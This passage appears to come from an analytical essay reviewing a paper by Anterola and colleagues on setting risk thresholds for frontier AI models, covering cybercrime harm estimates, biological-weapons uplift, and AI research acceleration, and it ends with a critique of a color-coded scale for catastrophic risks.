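In the earlier example, criminals made 1,000 attempts a year and each success cost $10 million. If a model raises their success rate from 1 to 2 percent, the added harm is 1,000 × (0.02 − 0.01) × $10 million, or $100 million a year. If restricting access cuts this to 30 percent, the added harm is $30 million. With an allowance of $50 million, the company could offer the model to selected customers but not to everyone, even though the capability level would be the same for both releases.

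Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Only some of their inputs rest on data.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm from cybercrime without AI | $500 billion, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion | A review of earlier estimates |
| How the total divides among ten kinds of attack | For example, $80 billion for phishing | Guesses chosen to add up to $500 billion |
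| Extra attacks because of AI | 2 to 20 percent, depending on the kind | Guesses |
| Success rate of AI-assisted attacks on large companies | 60 percent | Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Success rates of other AI-assisted attacks | 0.1 to 30 percent | Guesses |
| Effect of each form of access | From almost 0 to 2 | Guesses |

For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20 percent more with it. If 12 percent of the extra 16 million attempts succeed and each costs the victim $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. Adding up all ten kinds of attack gives these totals:

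| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Only the company's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the threshold in California's legal definition of a catastrophe. The law applies that threshold to a single incident, while their totals cover a year of mostly small crimes. To get below $1 billion, Anthropic would have to reduce the danger to about 1.5 percent of its level with open public access. Vetting customers appears to achieve this easily, but only because the researchers assumed that vetting works very well. If the danger remaining after vetting is a little more than three times their estimate, the total for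 vetted customers would also exceed $1 billion.

They acknowledge these weaknesses and rely only on the broad conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm. That conclusion holds even if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, which would lower the total to $13.6 billion. They also left out AI's help to defenders. If defenders prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the simplest and most common attacks, the original total would fall to $30.7 billion.

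Other choices could raise or lower the total. The calculation counts only extra attacks, so it assumes that criminals who were already active gain nothing from AI. If those criminals also reached the success rates that the paper gives for simpler and mid-level AI-assisted attacks, the added harm would be about $164 billion instead of $67.9 billion. On the other hand, multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack on a large company gives an overall rate of 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the 60 percent from the simulation. The paper calls this difference an open question.

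More seriously, the total depends very little on what the model can do. By the same method, a model that failed every simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, about 50 times the $1 billion reference. Most of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other simple crimes, where the estimated effect of AI is a guess that isn't based on a capability test. An official who treated the $1 billion reference as a strict limit would have to restrict much weaker models too.

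Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed capability threshold on the simulated attack rather than on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the attack at all with a fixed amount of computation. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while none of the earlier models they list had succeeded. A shared rule of this kind would have covered both models. In practice, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for hacking, while Anthropic had no hacking threshold to apply to Mythos Preview.

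Outsiders can repeat this test, which makes it a better standard than a phrase such as "meaningful help". The proposed rule applies when the lower end of the statistical interval for the success rate is above zero. This requirement was meant to protect against a single lucky result, but with the chosen type of interval, one success in ten attempts meets it. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has about a 40 percent chance of meeting the rule in ten attempts, so testers would need many more attempts to classify such models consistently.

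### Biological weapons and AI research

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues did not calculate expected harm. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare that nobody can use past cases to estimate how often they would happen, how likely they would be to succeed or how many people each would kill. Experts can guess, but there are no outcomes to check their guesses against. The absence of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk without advanced AI, as Murray and colleagues note, but it shows little about how much risk a new model would add.

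Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues found no test that the best models had not already mastered, that several companies accepted, and that covered every stage from planning an attack to carrying it out. Most tests cover the early stages, which depend on information, and few cover the later ones, which require materials and practical skill.

An attacker has to succeed at every stage. If attackers already have a 90 percent chance of getting through the planning stage, even perfect advice can raise their overall chance of success by only a ninth. If they have a 1 percent chance of getting through a later stage, help there could raise their overall chance as much as a hundredfold. A model could therefore score perfectly on every planning test while adding little to the danger, and a modest improvement at a later stage could matter much more. Anterola and colleagues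 warn that laboratory automation and specialized design software are already weakening some of the later barriers.

A future threshold might apply if experts' estimates implied that AI at least doubled the chance of a successful attack, mainly by helping at the hardest stages. Nobody has yet collected those estimates in a form that all the companies accept. Until someone does, people will disagree about how far AI's help at one stage raises the chance of a complete attack.

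The paper does not estimate harm from automated AI research. Faster research could make every other danger arrive sooner, but it doesn't lead to one particular kind of disaster, and nothing like it has happened before. Anterola and colleagues instead propose a limit on speed, which a company would cross if AI made progress five times as fast as normal for at least three months.

The rule comes from comparing OpenAI's definition with Anthropic's. Progress at five times the normal rate for three months produces 15 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual. Progress at twice the normal rate for a year produces 24 months' worth, also 12 more than usual. The two definitions therefore describe the same amount of extra progress, if OpenAI's "several months" means three. The authors chose the faster version as the minimum that every company should already accept.

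They then tested it on Mythos Preview with Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145, and Mythos Preview scored 161 a little over four months later, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. The normal rate, based on two earlier Claude models, was about 16.4 points a year. Progress was about 2.7 times as fast as normal, well short of five times.

The result depends on setting the threshold at five times the normal rate. A company progressing at 2.7 times the normal rate would gain an extra year of progress in about seven months but never cross the threshold. A company whose progress doubled because of automation could meet Anthropic's definition but not this one. The index also can't show whether AI caused the improvement. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress may justify precautions whatever the cause, because it leaves less time to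 prepare for other dangers. That is a reasonable argument for a speed limit, but the rule doesn't estimate harm or likelihood, so officials would still have to decide how much acceleration is too much.

### A color for each danger

In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger proposed a scale for disasters that threaten all of humanity, inspired by the Torino scale for asteroids. Their scale has six colors, from white to purple. If scientists know the probability of a disaster over the next 100 years, that probability determines the color, with possible adjustments for severity and other factors. Otherwise, the color depends on how much preventive action the danger requires.

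Turchin and Denkenberger rated AI red. They put nanotechnology, synthetic biology and full-scale nuclear war one step lower, at orange. They rated natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming yellow, and asteroids green. They wanted experts to be able to tell the public that AI is more dangerous than asteroids without defending a number that nobody can measure.

Defining a color by the effort it calls for can be circular when the danger has no known probability. If an official asks how much effort to spend on AI safety, the experts answer that AI is red. If the official asks why, they answer that AI requires the amount of effort that goes with red. The official learns the experts' conclusion but gets no independent reason to accept it. A biosafety level is also a set of precautions, but an assessor chooses it based on the microbe and the planned work, and can give those as the reasons.

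The scale is not circular if experts can determine the required action without relying on the risk's color. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that they often can, because the right precautions against a disaster of this size are "not very sensitive to the probability". This is true of cheap precautions, which people can support even when they disagree about likelihood.

An expensive precaution is worth its cost only if the disaster is likely enough. Experts who recommend one are therefore usually assuming that the probability is above some minimum, and an official who rejects one may be assuming that it is below some maximum. A color-coded hazard level hides the experts' disagreement with a skeptic about likelihood without resolving it.

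The scale also makes two kinds of rating look alike. Astronomers can defend a green rating for asteroids by counting the objects and calculating their orbits. The red rating for AI depends on what a group of experts thinks governments should do, and a different group might choose orange or purple. Anyone who used the colors to divide a budget between the two dangers would be comparing a measured probability with a policy recommendation.
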